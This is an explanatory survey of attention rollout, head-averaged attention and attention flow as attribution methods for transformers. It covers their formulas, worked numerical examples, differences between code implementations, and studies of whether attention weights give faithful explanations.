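# Attention rollout and head-averaged attention as explanations of transformer predictions

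## What are attention weights, and what would it take for them to explain a prediction?

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of tokens (pieces of words, or square patches of an image) and uses attention to update each token with information from the others. Attention gives each token a set of weights, one for every token in the sequence, that determine how much information it receives from each. A large weight seems to indicate importance, so researchers often draw the weights as a heat map over a sentence or image and read the map as an explanation of what the model did.

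Two methods produce such maps with little computation. Head-averaged attention is the mean of the sets of weights that a layer computes in parallel. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies these means across the layers to estimate how much each input token contributed to the result. Whether either map shows what the model relied on depends on what the weights do inside the network and on what counts as an explanation.

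### One token's path through a layer

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the verb after a phrase is singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the answer is singular because the verb agrees with "key", although "cabinets" suggests a plural.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, described the layer that later transformers vary. In their base model each token arrives as a vector of 512 numbers. A head, one of several attention computations that run in parallel, multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. (The key vector has nothing to do with the word "key" in the example.) The head then compares the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ by taking their dot product, divides by the square root of the vectors'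 length $d_k$, and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive ones that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each score is a dot product divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, because dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

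The weights $A_{ij}$ make up the head's attention matrix. Row $i$ corresponds to the token that receives information, column $j$ to the token that information comes from, and each row sums to one. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The value vector $v_j$ determines what token $j$ contributes and in which direction it changes token $i$'s representation, while the weight only scales that contribution.

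The base model has eight heads per layer. It joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, which amounts to giving each head its own projection $W_h$ and adding up the eight results. A head with striking weights may therefore contribute little, if its projection is small. Next comes the residual connection: the layer adds the token's old vector back to the sum, so "key" keeps its own representation even when every head draws on other words. A normalisation step rescales the vector. A small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token separately, expanding it to 2,048 numbers and compressing it to 512 again, and a second residual connection and normalisation close the layer. In symbols, for a token that enters as $x_i$ and leaves as $y_i$:

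$$u_i = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(x_i + \sum_h W_h \sum_j A^{(h)}_{ij} v^{(h)}_j\Big), \qquad y_i = \mathrm{Norm}\big(u_i + \mathrm{MLP}(u_i)\big)$$

Many later models, GPT-2 among them, normalise before each step instead of after it, but the ingredients are the same.

Attention weights appear in only one place in that pair of equations. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier from Google, the attention modules hold 32.7 per cent of the roughly 86 million parameters, according to Knights's *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026). That share includes the matrices that produce the value vectors and the projections. For this reason, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for the propagation that rollout encodes, not for what happens to the model's hidden vectors.

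### From the last layer to a prediction

A transformer stacks many such layers, each taking the previous layer's output vectors as input. A classifier needs a single vector, which usually comes from the CLS token, an extra token that doesn't represent any word or patch. Each layer adds information from the other tokens to the CLS vector, and the final CLS vector goes to the classifier. To explain a classification from attention, one therefore looks at the CLS row of the attention matrix.

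People condense attention weights because there are so many of them. ViT-B/16 splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches, which makes 197 tokens with CLS, so each attention matrix has 197 × 197 = 38,809 entries. The model has twelve layers of twelve heads, so one image produces 144 matrices, or about 5.6 million weights.

Image classifiers of this kind are encoders, in which every token can draw on every other. A decoder generates text one token at a time, and a causal mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The last token can still draw on the whole sequence, so the model predicts the next token from that position and doesn't need a CLS token. The first token can draw only on itself. Early tokens can also receive weight from more positions than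 late ones can. Abnar and Zuidema worked with an unmasked encoder and warned that their method would favour the start of the text on a decoder unless this was corrected for.

### What an explanation has to do

An attribution method gives each part of the input an attribution score, a number meant to express how much that part contributed to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish two qualities of such explanations. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model" (as quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, 2023). For example, if a classifier recognises a bird by the branch it usually sits on, a map of attribution scores that highlights the branch is faithful even though it looks wrong to a person, while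 one that highlights the bird is plausible but unfaithful.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is more critical of plausibility, which it treats as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach and to check one another's understanding, but also to justify themselves and to persuade, and the paper considers the pursuit of plausible AI explanations an ethical issue.

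Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg objected to the habit of declaring a method unfaithful after finding one counter-example, because hardly any method would pass that test. They asked instead to what degree, and how often, we can expect an explanation to be faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent definition that can be checked. It defines an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input. Validity means that the interventions are of a kind that occurred in the model's training.

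For an attention map, agreement means roughly that hiding a heavily weighted token changes the prediction more than hiding a lightly weighted one. Perturbation tests check this by removing or restoring parts of the input in the order of their scores. Validity is harder to satisfy, because a vision model that never saw a greyed-out patch in training may react to the grey as well as to the loss of what was underneath.

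How faithful attention appears can depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes an experiment that feeds attribution maps from a teacher model into a student's attention mechanism and measures how much better the student then reproduces the teacher's translations. Attention weights tied for best with a method that blanks out value vectors, ahead of several gradient methods, with gains of 20 to 30 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between translations. This result supports attention, but the set-up may favour it because the student receives every map through its own attention weights. A map can also help a student copy a translation without predicting what would happen if a source word were removed.

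Attribution methods also differ in whether they explain a specific class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, a class-specific method can produce one map for "dog" and another for "cat", while a class-agnostic method gives the same map for both. Rollout is class-agnostic because it uses only the attention matrices, which the model computes before the classifier scores any class. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) defends its use of rollout on bird photographs on the grounds that each picture contains a single labelled object. This is reasonable if the aim is to see which parts of the image the model attends to, but it helps less in explaining why the model chose one species over a similar one. For that, the paper adds a variant of rollout that weights attention by gradients.

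Gradient-based methods run a backward pass through the network to find how much the score of a class would change if an input or internal value changed slightly. Gradient-free methods use only forward passes, and rollout needs just one. A gradient-free method can still be class-specific. One example is blank-out, which Abnar and Zuidema compared with their maps. It replaces each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measures the effect on the probability of the correct class, which takes one extra forward pass per word.

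### Why attention looks like an explanation

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could, as a side benefit of their design, make models more interpretable, and noted that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Three years later Abnar and Zuidema called visualising the weights the "easiest and most popular approach" to interpreting a model's decisions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the attention map as still the most-cited candidate for attribution in transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark on image models, includes rollout alongside gradient-based methods and relevance propagation.

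Attention weights are appealing as explanations partly because the forward pass already computes them, so they take almost no extra work to obtain. They are positive and sum to one, which makes them look like shares of credit. In a vision transformer, the CLS row can be reshaped into a grid and laid over the image. A more substantive reason is that, within the stack, only attention moves information between tokens. The MLP and normalisation process each token separately, so a word that no chain of attention connects to CLS cannot affect the classification.

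A token needs a connection to influence the prediction, but the weight of that connection does not measure its influence, which also depends on the value vectors, the projections and everything downstream. The softmax makes the weights in every row sum to one, whether or not any of the tokens matters to the prediction. Weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot show that "cabinets" pulls towards the wrong answer. On an attention map, "key" and "cabinets" may both look important.

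### Two uses from 2026

Knights fine-tuned ViT-B/16 so that its rollout maps would resemble maps of where people look, from a dataset that approximates gaze with mouse activity. The training objective penalised both the mismatch between the rollout and human maps and any drift of the final CLS vector from its original value. He updated only the attention modules. He chose rollout over last-layer attention because rollout follows information through the residual connections of all twelve layers.

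The tuned model's maps matched human fixations better than the original's on all five measures, and better than those of a control model trained with each image paired with another image's fixations. The original model already gave more attention to people and animals than to inanimate objects, as human viewers do, and tuning increased that difference. The only preference that tuning reversed was for object size. The original gave slightly more attention to large objects than to small ones (a density of 0.27 against 0.26), whereas people favour small ones. After tuning, the model also gave more attention to small objects (0.30 against 0.29). Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, stayed level, with a Bayes factor of 222 in favour of no difference.

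Knights presents this as a gain in interpretability with no loss of accuracy. In the terms above, it is a gain in plausibility: all five measures compare the map with human behaviour, and none tests how the classifier responds when part of an image is hidden. The unchanged accuracy also gives some reason for caution. Training changed the map while leaving the CLS vector nearly the same, which suggests that the two can vary somewhat independently. This evidence is limited, because the shift was small (the entropy of the maps, which measures their spread, fell from 15.42 to 15.38 bits, against 14.99 for people) and equal accuracy does not guarantee identical predictions. Still, if training can move the map towards human gaze without changing the classifier's average performance, the map is an uncertain guide to what the classifier uses.

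Other papers use rollout in similar ways. *Co-Annotator* (2026) describes a retinal disease model trained to align its rollout with experts' gaze. *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning* (2026) shows rollout maps as qualitative evidence that a training method directs attention to the relevant object.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, claimed much less for the method. They trained a simulated racing car to avoid collisions with the help of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP compared each camera frame with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and the car was trained to keep the resulting danger score low. To see what CLIP responded to, they drew rollout maps for three frames. Attention was diffuse when the track was empty and shifted towards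 a barrel when one stood in the car's path, while the danger score rose from 0.619 to 0.634. They offered the maps "strictly as a qualitative sanity check" and cautioned against reading them as a faithful explanation.

The caution is appropriate because three frames are few and a seven-by-seven grid of patches is coarse. CLIP's image encoder also processes the frame without the text as input, so rollout would give the same map whether the text was "about to crash" or "driving safely". The maps can show that the barrel received attention, but not that it raised the danger score.

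## How are head-averaged attention and attention rollout calculated?

Averaging over heads is the first step of both methods. A layer with $H$ heads has $H$ attention matrices, and their mean is

$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}$$

Each row of the averaged matrix still sums to one. In ViT-B/16, averaging reduces 144 attention matrices to twelve, one per layer. It weights every head equally, even one with a small projection.

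The simplest map is the CLS row of the last layer's head-averaged attention, $\bar A^{(L)}$. Another common map is the CLS row of the average over all layers, $\frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell \bar A^{(\ell)}$. Chefer, Gur and Wolf objected in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) that averaging over layers blurs the signal and ignores the layers' different roles.

The columns of both maps are also hard to interpret because they refer to different things at different layers. In the first layer, a token's column refers to the token as it entered the model. In the second, it refers to the token's vector after one round of attention, which may consist largely of information from other tokens. A large weight in a late layer therefore falls on a mixture of information from several tokens, and neither map shows what went into it.

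A model with two layers and three tokens, CLS, a and b, is enough to show this. Suppose the head-averaged weights are

$$\bar A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar A^{(2)}_{\mathrm{CLS}} = (0.2,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

with rows and columns in the order CLS, a, b. The classifier never uses the other two rows of layer 2. Last-layer attention gives a 0.8 and b nothing. Yet in layer 1 token a drew 0.8 of its own attention from b, so much of what CLS reads from a may have come from b.

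### The rollout formula

Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout to trace such mixtures back to the input. They started from the residual connection. If one ignores the value vectors, the projections, the normalisation and the MLP, a layer turns the token vectors $V$ into $V + \bar A V$, which equals $(I + \bar A)V$. The identity matrix $I$, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, stands for that connection. The rows of $I + \bar A$ sum to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halved them and multiplied the layers together:

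$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(I + \bar A^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

The weight of ½ reflects an assumption that the residual path and the attention contribute equally in every layer. The first layer's matrix is on the right of the product because it acts on the input first. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s final representation that rollout assigns to input token $j$. Multiplying matrices whose rows sum to one produces another such matrix, so the shares in the CLS row of $R$ also sum to one.

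In the example, the CLS row of $\hat A^{(2)}$ is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The CLS row of $\hat A^{(1)}$ is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and its row for a is (0.05, 0.55, 0.4). The CLS row of the product is therefore

$$0.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2) + 0.4 \times (0.05,\ 0.55,\ 0.4) = (0.38,\ 0.34,\ 0.28)$$

Token b, which last-layer attention left at zero, is now close behind a. The same weights give quite different scores under other rules:

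| Map | CLS | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, mean over heads | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Mean over heads and layers | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Product without the identity | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

### A sum over paths

Multiplying the layers' matrices sums the weights of paths between tokens. A path starts at CLS in the last layer and passes through one token at each layer down to the input. Its weight is the product of the weights along it. Three paths lead to b: through CLS (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), through a (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and through b itself (0 × 0.9 = 0), for a total of 0.28. In ViT-B/16, about 10²⁵ paths lead from the final CLS vector to each patch, and matrix multiplication sums their weights without computing each path separately.

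Rollout can also be pictured as a random walk that starts at CLS in the last layer. At each layer, the walk stays where it is with probability one half, and otherwise jumps to a token drawn according to the current token's attention row. The CLS row of $R$ gives the probability that the walk ends at each input token. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) describes rollout this way, as a Markov chain (a random process in which each step depends only on the current position) whose probabilities change from layer to layer.

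Multiplying out the brackets shows why rollout and the plain product disagree about b. With two layers,

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(I + \bar A^{(1)} + \bar A^{(2)} + \bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}\big)$$

So rollout averages four cases, in which information passes through attention in neither layer, only the first, only the second, or both. Token a gets 0.8 more weight than token b when only layer 2's attention is used, b gets 0.56 more than a when both layers' attention is used, and the two get equal weight when only layer 1's is used. Token a therefore still has the higher average. With twelve layers there are 4,096 such cases, which all count equally in the average.

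Rola writes the factor in a more general form, $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha \bar A$, where α is an assumed constant that sets the share given to attention. Setting α to ½ gives rollout, and setting it to 1 gives the product without the identity. In the example, token a scores higher than token b as long as 0.8(1 − α) is larger than 0.56α, so raising α from ½ to above about 0.59 changes which token the map ranks as more important.

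Some descriptions of rollout omit the identity matrix. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), a programming tutorial, quotes the original Vision Transformer paper, which describes averaging the attention weights over heads and then multiplying the matrices of all layers. Taken literally, this is the calculation in the last row of the table, but the tutorial's own code adds the identity and renormalises.

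### From the CLS row to a heat map

For a text classifier, the CLS row already has one score per token. For an image, Roy Gosthipaty and Paul first drop the entry for CLS (or two entries, if the model has a second special token). The remaining 196 scores of ViT-B/16 form a 14 by 14 grid, with one cell for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Their code divides the grid by its largest value, enlarges it to the size of the image and multiplies the image by it, so that heavily weighted regions stay bright and the rest turns dark.

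Turning the weights into a map loses some information. In the example, dropping CLS removes 0.38 of the total, and rescaling turns 0.34 and 0.28 into 1 and 0.82. The brightest patch always has full brightness, whether it received a third of the weight or a hundredth, so brightness can't be compared between two images' maps. Interpolation also makes the edges of a region look more precise than a grid of 196 cells allows.

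Some models have no CLS token. The age-prediction models in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* average the final vectors of all tokens, and each token represents one measurement, such as a blood marker. For these models, the paper sums each column of $R$. Dividing those sums by the number of tokens gives the average row, which is the natural counterpart of the CLS row when every token contributes equally to the output. The paper also averages $R$ over a whole dataset to get one ranking of the variables instead of one map per person. It multiplies the layers' matrices before averaging, and averaging the attention matrices over the dataset first would generally give a different result.

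### Maps for a single head

Rollout can also show what one head contributes. Following head 3 through every layer would assume that heads don't exchange information, although each layer adds up their outputs. Abnar and Zuidema therefore kept the heads separate only in the layer of interest and merged them in all the layers below:

$$R^{(i,k)} = \hat A^{(i,k)}\,\hat A^{(i-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

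Here $\hat A^{(i,k)}$ is the matrix of head $k$ in layer $i$, mixed with the identity as before. Their appendix prints the index $i$ on both factors, but according to the accompanying explanation, the second factor covers the layers below. Suppose the CLS row of layer 2 in the example is the mean of two heads, (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The recipe gives (0.435, 0.305, 0.26) for the first head and (0.325, 0.375, 0.30) for the second. The mean of these results is the full rollout row, so for the last layer the recipe splits the rollout map exactly among the heads.

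*EEGChaT* (2025), which describes a model that selects channels from electrodes implanted in the brain, computes a separate rollout for each head number across all layers instead of averaging the heads. The paper hypothesises that heads in the same position learn related features at successive depths. Nothing in a standard transformer enforces this. Swapping two heads within a layer, together with their projections, would change the per-head rollouts but not the model's output. Averaging avoids this problem because its paths can change heads at every layer.

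### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow alongside rollout. It uses the same graph of tokens and layers, with the identity matrix mixed into the attention weights, but treats each weight as the most that can flow along that edge. At every token between the source and the target, inflow must equal outflow. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the CLS token in the last layer.

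A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its weight is the minimum of the weights along it, not their product. In the example, tokens a and b can each receive 0.2 through CLS and 0.4 through a, so they tie at 0.6. In a deeper model, paths to the same token can share a pipe, so adding up their separate capacities would overstate the total. A maximum-flow algorithm has to find the division of shared capacity that gives the largest total flow.

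Abnar and Zuidema found that attention flow spreads its scores over the set of most attended tokens, while rollout gives more focused patterns. They regarded rollout as stricter because it passes on information in proportion to the attention weights, whereas flow calculates the most that could pass. Flow scores don't sum to one because each input token has its own maximum-flow problem.

Solving one maximum-flow problem for all input tokens together may not give each token a unique score. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, build a network with an extra source joined to every final token and an extra target joined to every input token. In their version of attention flow, the capacities are the head-averaged weights without the identity. They point out that such a network often has more than one maximum flow. These flows have the same total but can divide it differently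 among the input tokens. Solving the three-token example jointly, with CLS as the only source and the same capacities as before, always gives a total of 1, but b's share can be anything from 0 to 0.6.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the solution unique by adding a penalty that grows as a flow approaches zero or the capacity of its pipe. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors by a rule from game theory. The total here is the flow, not the model's output. They define the value of any group of tokens as the sum of its members' flows, so each token's Shapley value is its own flow. The theorem makes the division well defined, but it doesn't show that the division matches what the prediction depends on.

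### Cost

According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation needed for a model with $d$ layers and $n$ tokens grows as $O(d n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2 n^4)$ for flow.

The figure for rollout is right if one needs only the CLS row. One takes that row from the last layer's matrix and multiplies it by each lower layer's matrix in turn, which takes $n^2$ multiplications per layer. Computing the whole matrix $R$ by ordinary matrix multiplication takes $n^3$ per layer. For ViT-B/16, the row needs about 430,000 multiplications and the full matrix about 84 million. Published code usually computes the full matrix and discards all but one row. At 197 tokens, the difference hardly matters on current hardware. At 10,000 tokens, the full matrix would take 10,000 times as much work as the single row.

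Flow takes far more computation than rollout. Its graph has about $d n^2$ edges, or 466,000 for ViT-B/16, and the stated bound on its computation is the square of that number. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies this bound by sixteen, while the computation for a single row of rollout grows by a factor of four. Chefer and colleagues excluded flow from their experiments because it was too slow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht name the growth in running time as the main limitation of their own method, though they found its practical running time comparable to that of other attribution methods.

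Rollout needs the attention matrices themselves, but many current models use fused attention, which computes a layer's output without storing the full matrix. An attention viewer on Hugging Face, for models from the image library timm, switches fused attention off before running the model. The forward pass then takes more memory and usually more time than it would with fused attention.

### Choices in code that change the map

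Programs that offer "attention rollout" don't all compute the formula above. The version in PyHealth, a library for models of patient records, stays close to it. It takes the mean over heads, mixes in the identity matrix with weight ½, and multiplies the layers in the right order. But if attention works on whole hospital visits, PyHealth copies each visit's score to every diagnosis code in that visit, so codes from the same visit always get the same score.

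Other programs combine the heads differently. *AttentionRollout* in PnPXAI, a library of explanation methods, takes the minimum over heads by default but can also use the mean or maximum. Suppose one head of twelve gives a patch a weight of 0.9 and the others give it zero, while every head gives a second patch 0.05. The first patch scores slightly higher than the second with the mean (0.075 against 0.05) and much higher with the maximum (0.9 against 0.05), but lower with the minimum (0 against 0.05).

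Taking the minimum or maximum over heads also changes the balance between attention and the residual connection, because the rows no longer sum to one. If a row sums to $s$, mixing it half and half with the identity and renormalising gives attention a share of $s/(1+s)$. The effective α is therefore 0.29 for a row of minima that sums to 0.4 and 0.67 for a row of maxima that sums to 2. The second value is past the point where a and b swapped places in the example, so the choice of head rule can change the ranking through α alone.

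Discarding low weights has a similar effect. By default, both PnPXAI and the Hugging Face viewer set the lowest 90 per cent of each layer's averaged or otherwise combined weights to zero. In ViT-B/16 that leaves about 3,900 of 38,809 weights, or 20 per token on average. The cut-off applies to the whole matrix rather than to each row, so a token that spreads its attention evenly can lose all its weights and keep only the identity, while one with concentrated attention keeps most of them. Part of the reason the maps look cleaner is therefore the threshold. Another script on Hugging Face takes the minimum by default and discards nothing.

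Renormalising doesn't change the ranking as long as nothing else has changed the row sums. Chefer and colleagues write the factor as $I + \bar A$, without the ½, and so does *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026). With $L$ layers, omitting the ½ makes every entry $2^L$ times as large but keeps the ranking the same. Once a program has discarded weights, the row sums differ and renormalising can change the ranking. The Hugging Face viewer mistakenly divides each entry by the sum for the column's token instead of the row's. This has no effect with plain averages, because all the sums are one, but at the default threshold it raises the scores of tokens whose own rows lost the most weight.

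Removing special tokens is safe only after the attention matrices have been multiplied. Dropping the CLS entry from a row of the final matrix doesn't change the patches' ranking. Deleting a token from every matrix before multiplying removes all paths through that token, and Rola notes that this produces a different Markov chain rather than part of the original.

Layer order is the easiest choice to overlook because the formula looks much the same either way. Chefer and colleagues write the product as $\hat A^{(1)}\cdots\hat A^{(B)}$, with the first block on the left. This matches the usual order if the blocks are numbered from the output backwards, as the paper numbers its layers. PnPXAI multiplies each new matrix on the right, so it reverses rollout's order unless its list of layers runs from last to first. Reversing the order makes the map depend on weights that cannot affect the prediction.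 In the three-token example, b's score would vary between 0.10 and 0.30 depending on what a and b attend to in layer 2, even though a classifier that reads only CLS does not use the result of that attention.

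## What is the evidence that raw attention weights are weak explanations?

Head-averaged attention and rollout use only attention weights, so they can't reveal anything about a prediction that the weights don't contain. In 2019, when many language models were still recurrent networks, researchers began to dispute how much the weights contain. Recurrent networks process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. A common kind, the BiLSTM, processes the text in both directions, so the hidden state for each word also reflects the words on either side.

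The models in question had a single attention layer, which gave each word's hidden state one weight and passed the weighted sum directly to a classifier. It is much easier for attention weights to explain a prediction in this setup than in a transformer with 144 attention matrices.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on seven text classification tasks, including classifying film reviews and hospital notes, and on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

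"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of words both methods rank in the same order. Kendall's τ is 1 if all pairs agree, 0 if half do and −1 if none do.

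For the BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across tasks and classes. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.47. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, attention and gradients had a τ of about 0.44, which means they ranked 72 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

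When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations between attention and gradients changed, ranging from 0.50 to 0.79. Both models used the same kind of attention layer, but its inputs differed. In the BiLSTM, the hidden state at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a heavy weight there does not necessarily mean that the word "waste" mattered.

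### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights a hundred times, keeping the hidden states fixed, to test whether other weights would have changed the prediction. In many texts where one word had most of the attention, shuffling barely changed the output.

They then searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. The divergence often came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial ones emphasised "was", but the model scored the review 0.01 with both. A reader shown only a heat map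 of the adversarial weights would have drawn a very different conclusion about the model.

However, when the model had predicted that a patient had diabetes, moving the attention elsewhere usually did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these patients' notes are very reliable signs of the disease, so the prediction depends on the model attending to them.

### Removing the heaviest weights

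*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer itself, which is easier than identifying the important words in the original text. Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers on four datasets with five or ten classes each. Some classifiers attended to words and others to whole sentences. Sixteen had an encoder that mixed information between neighbouring or distant words before the final attention layer, and the other eight had no such encoder.

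The basic test was to set one attention weight to zero, rescale the others to sum to one, and run the classifier on the result. Rescaling keeps the weighted sum from shrinking to a size the classifier never saw in training. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output distribution more than removing a random item. When it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect.

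Few of these removals changed the decision. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, for 84.2 to 89.6 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, the predicted class stayed the same whether the top sentence or a random one was removed. These documents often had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith pointed out that evidence can be redundant. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Removing just one of them can then make no difference, even though it is informative.

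They therefore also removed items one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order, but more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the sixteen models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all sixteen, it needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

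Two details favour attention. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item with the highest attention weight changed the decision more often than removing only the item with the largest gradient, so the gradient's advantage came from documents where several items had to be removed to change the decision. In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention was a better guide when each weight applied to a single word rather than a mixture of words.

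### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but disputed the experiments with altered weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter disagreed with Jain and Wallace partly about what counts as an explanation. If an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, like the reasons people give for their past actions, there can be several, and finding a second doesn't discredit the first. Testing such explanations requires human judges, whom Jain and Wallace did not consult. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that if an explanation must be faithful to how the model made its prediction, it matters whether the model can make the same predictions with very different attention.

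Wiegreffe and Pinter denied that Jain and Wallace had found a single trained model that produces the adversarial attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text, bypassing the parameters that normally compute attention. The search also had a lot of freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce one number, the probability that the review is positive. It would be surprising if only one combination worked.

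Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using BiLSTMs and six of the classification datasets. They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by training versions with attention fixed at equal weights for every word and comparing F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. On two sets of news articles, F1 fell by less than 0.01, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because a classifier that works equally well with uniform weights will tolerate shuffled ones. They kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, although it was a borderline case.

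They next measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight models that differed only in the random seed that sets the initial parameters. On SST, the weights were similar across seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, so adversarial weights that differ from the original are less remarkable for this group.

To meet their own objection, they then trained whole networks as adversaries. Each adversary had to imitate the original model's predictions $\hat y_b$ while moving its attention $\alpha_a$ away from the original's $\alpha_b$, by minimising

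$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the total variation distance between the predictions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the weights are, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method requires one set of parameters that works for every text.

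On each of the four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary whose attention differed from the original model's by more than 0.4 on average, out of a possible 0.69, with an F1 within 0.01 of the original's. Imitators trained with λ set to zero differed by only 0.04 to 0.10. How much the attention could change without lowering F1 depended on the dataset. On IMDB, the difference reached 0.615 with no loss of F1. On diabetes, a difference of 0.646 reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, which is lower than with uniform attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, but considerably less easy than the separate search for each text had made it seem.

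Last, they tested whether the weights were useful to a different model. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The table lists this classifier's F1 with different sets of weights, below the results for the BiLSTM.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
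| BiLSTM, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

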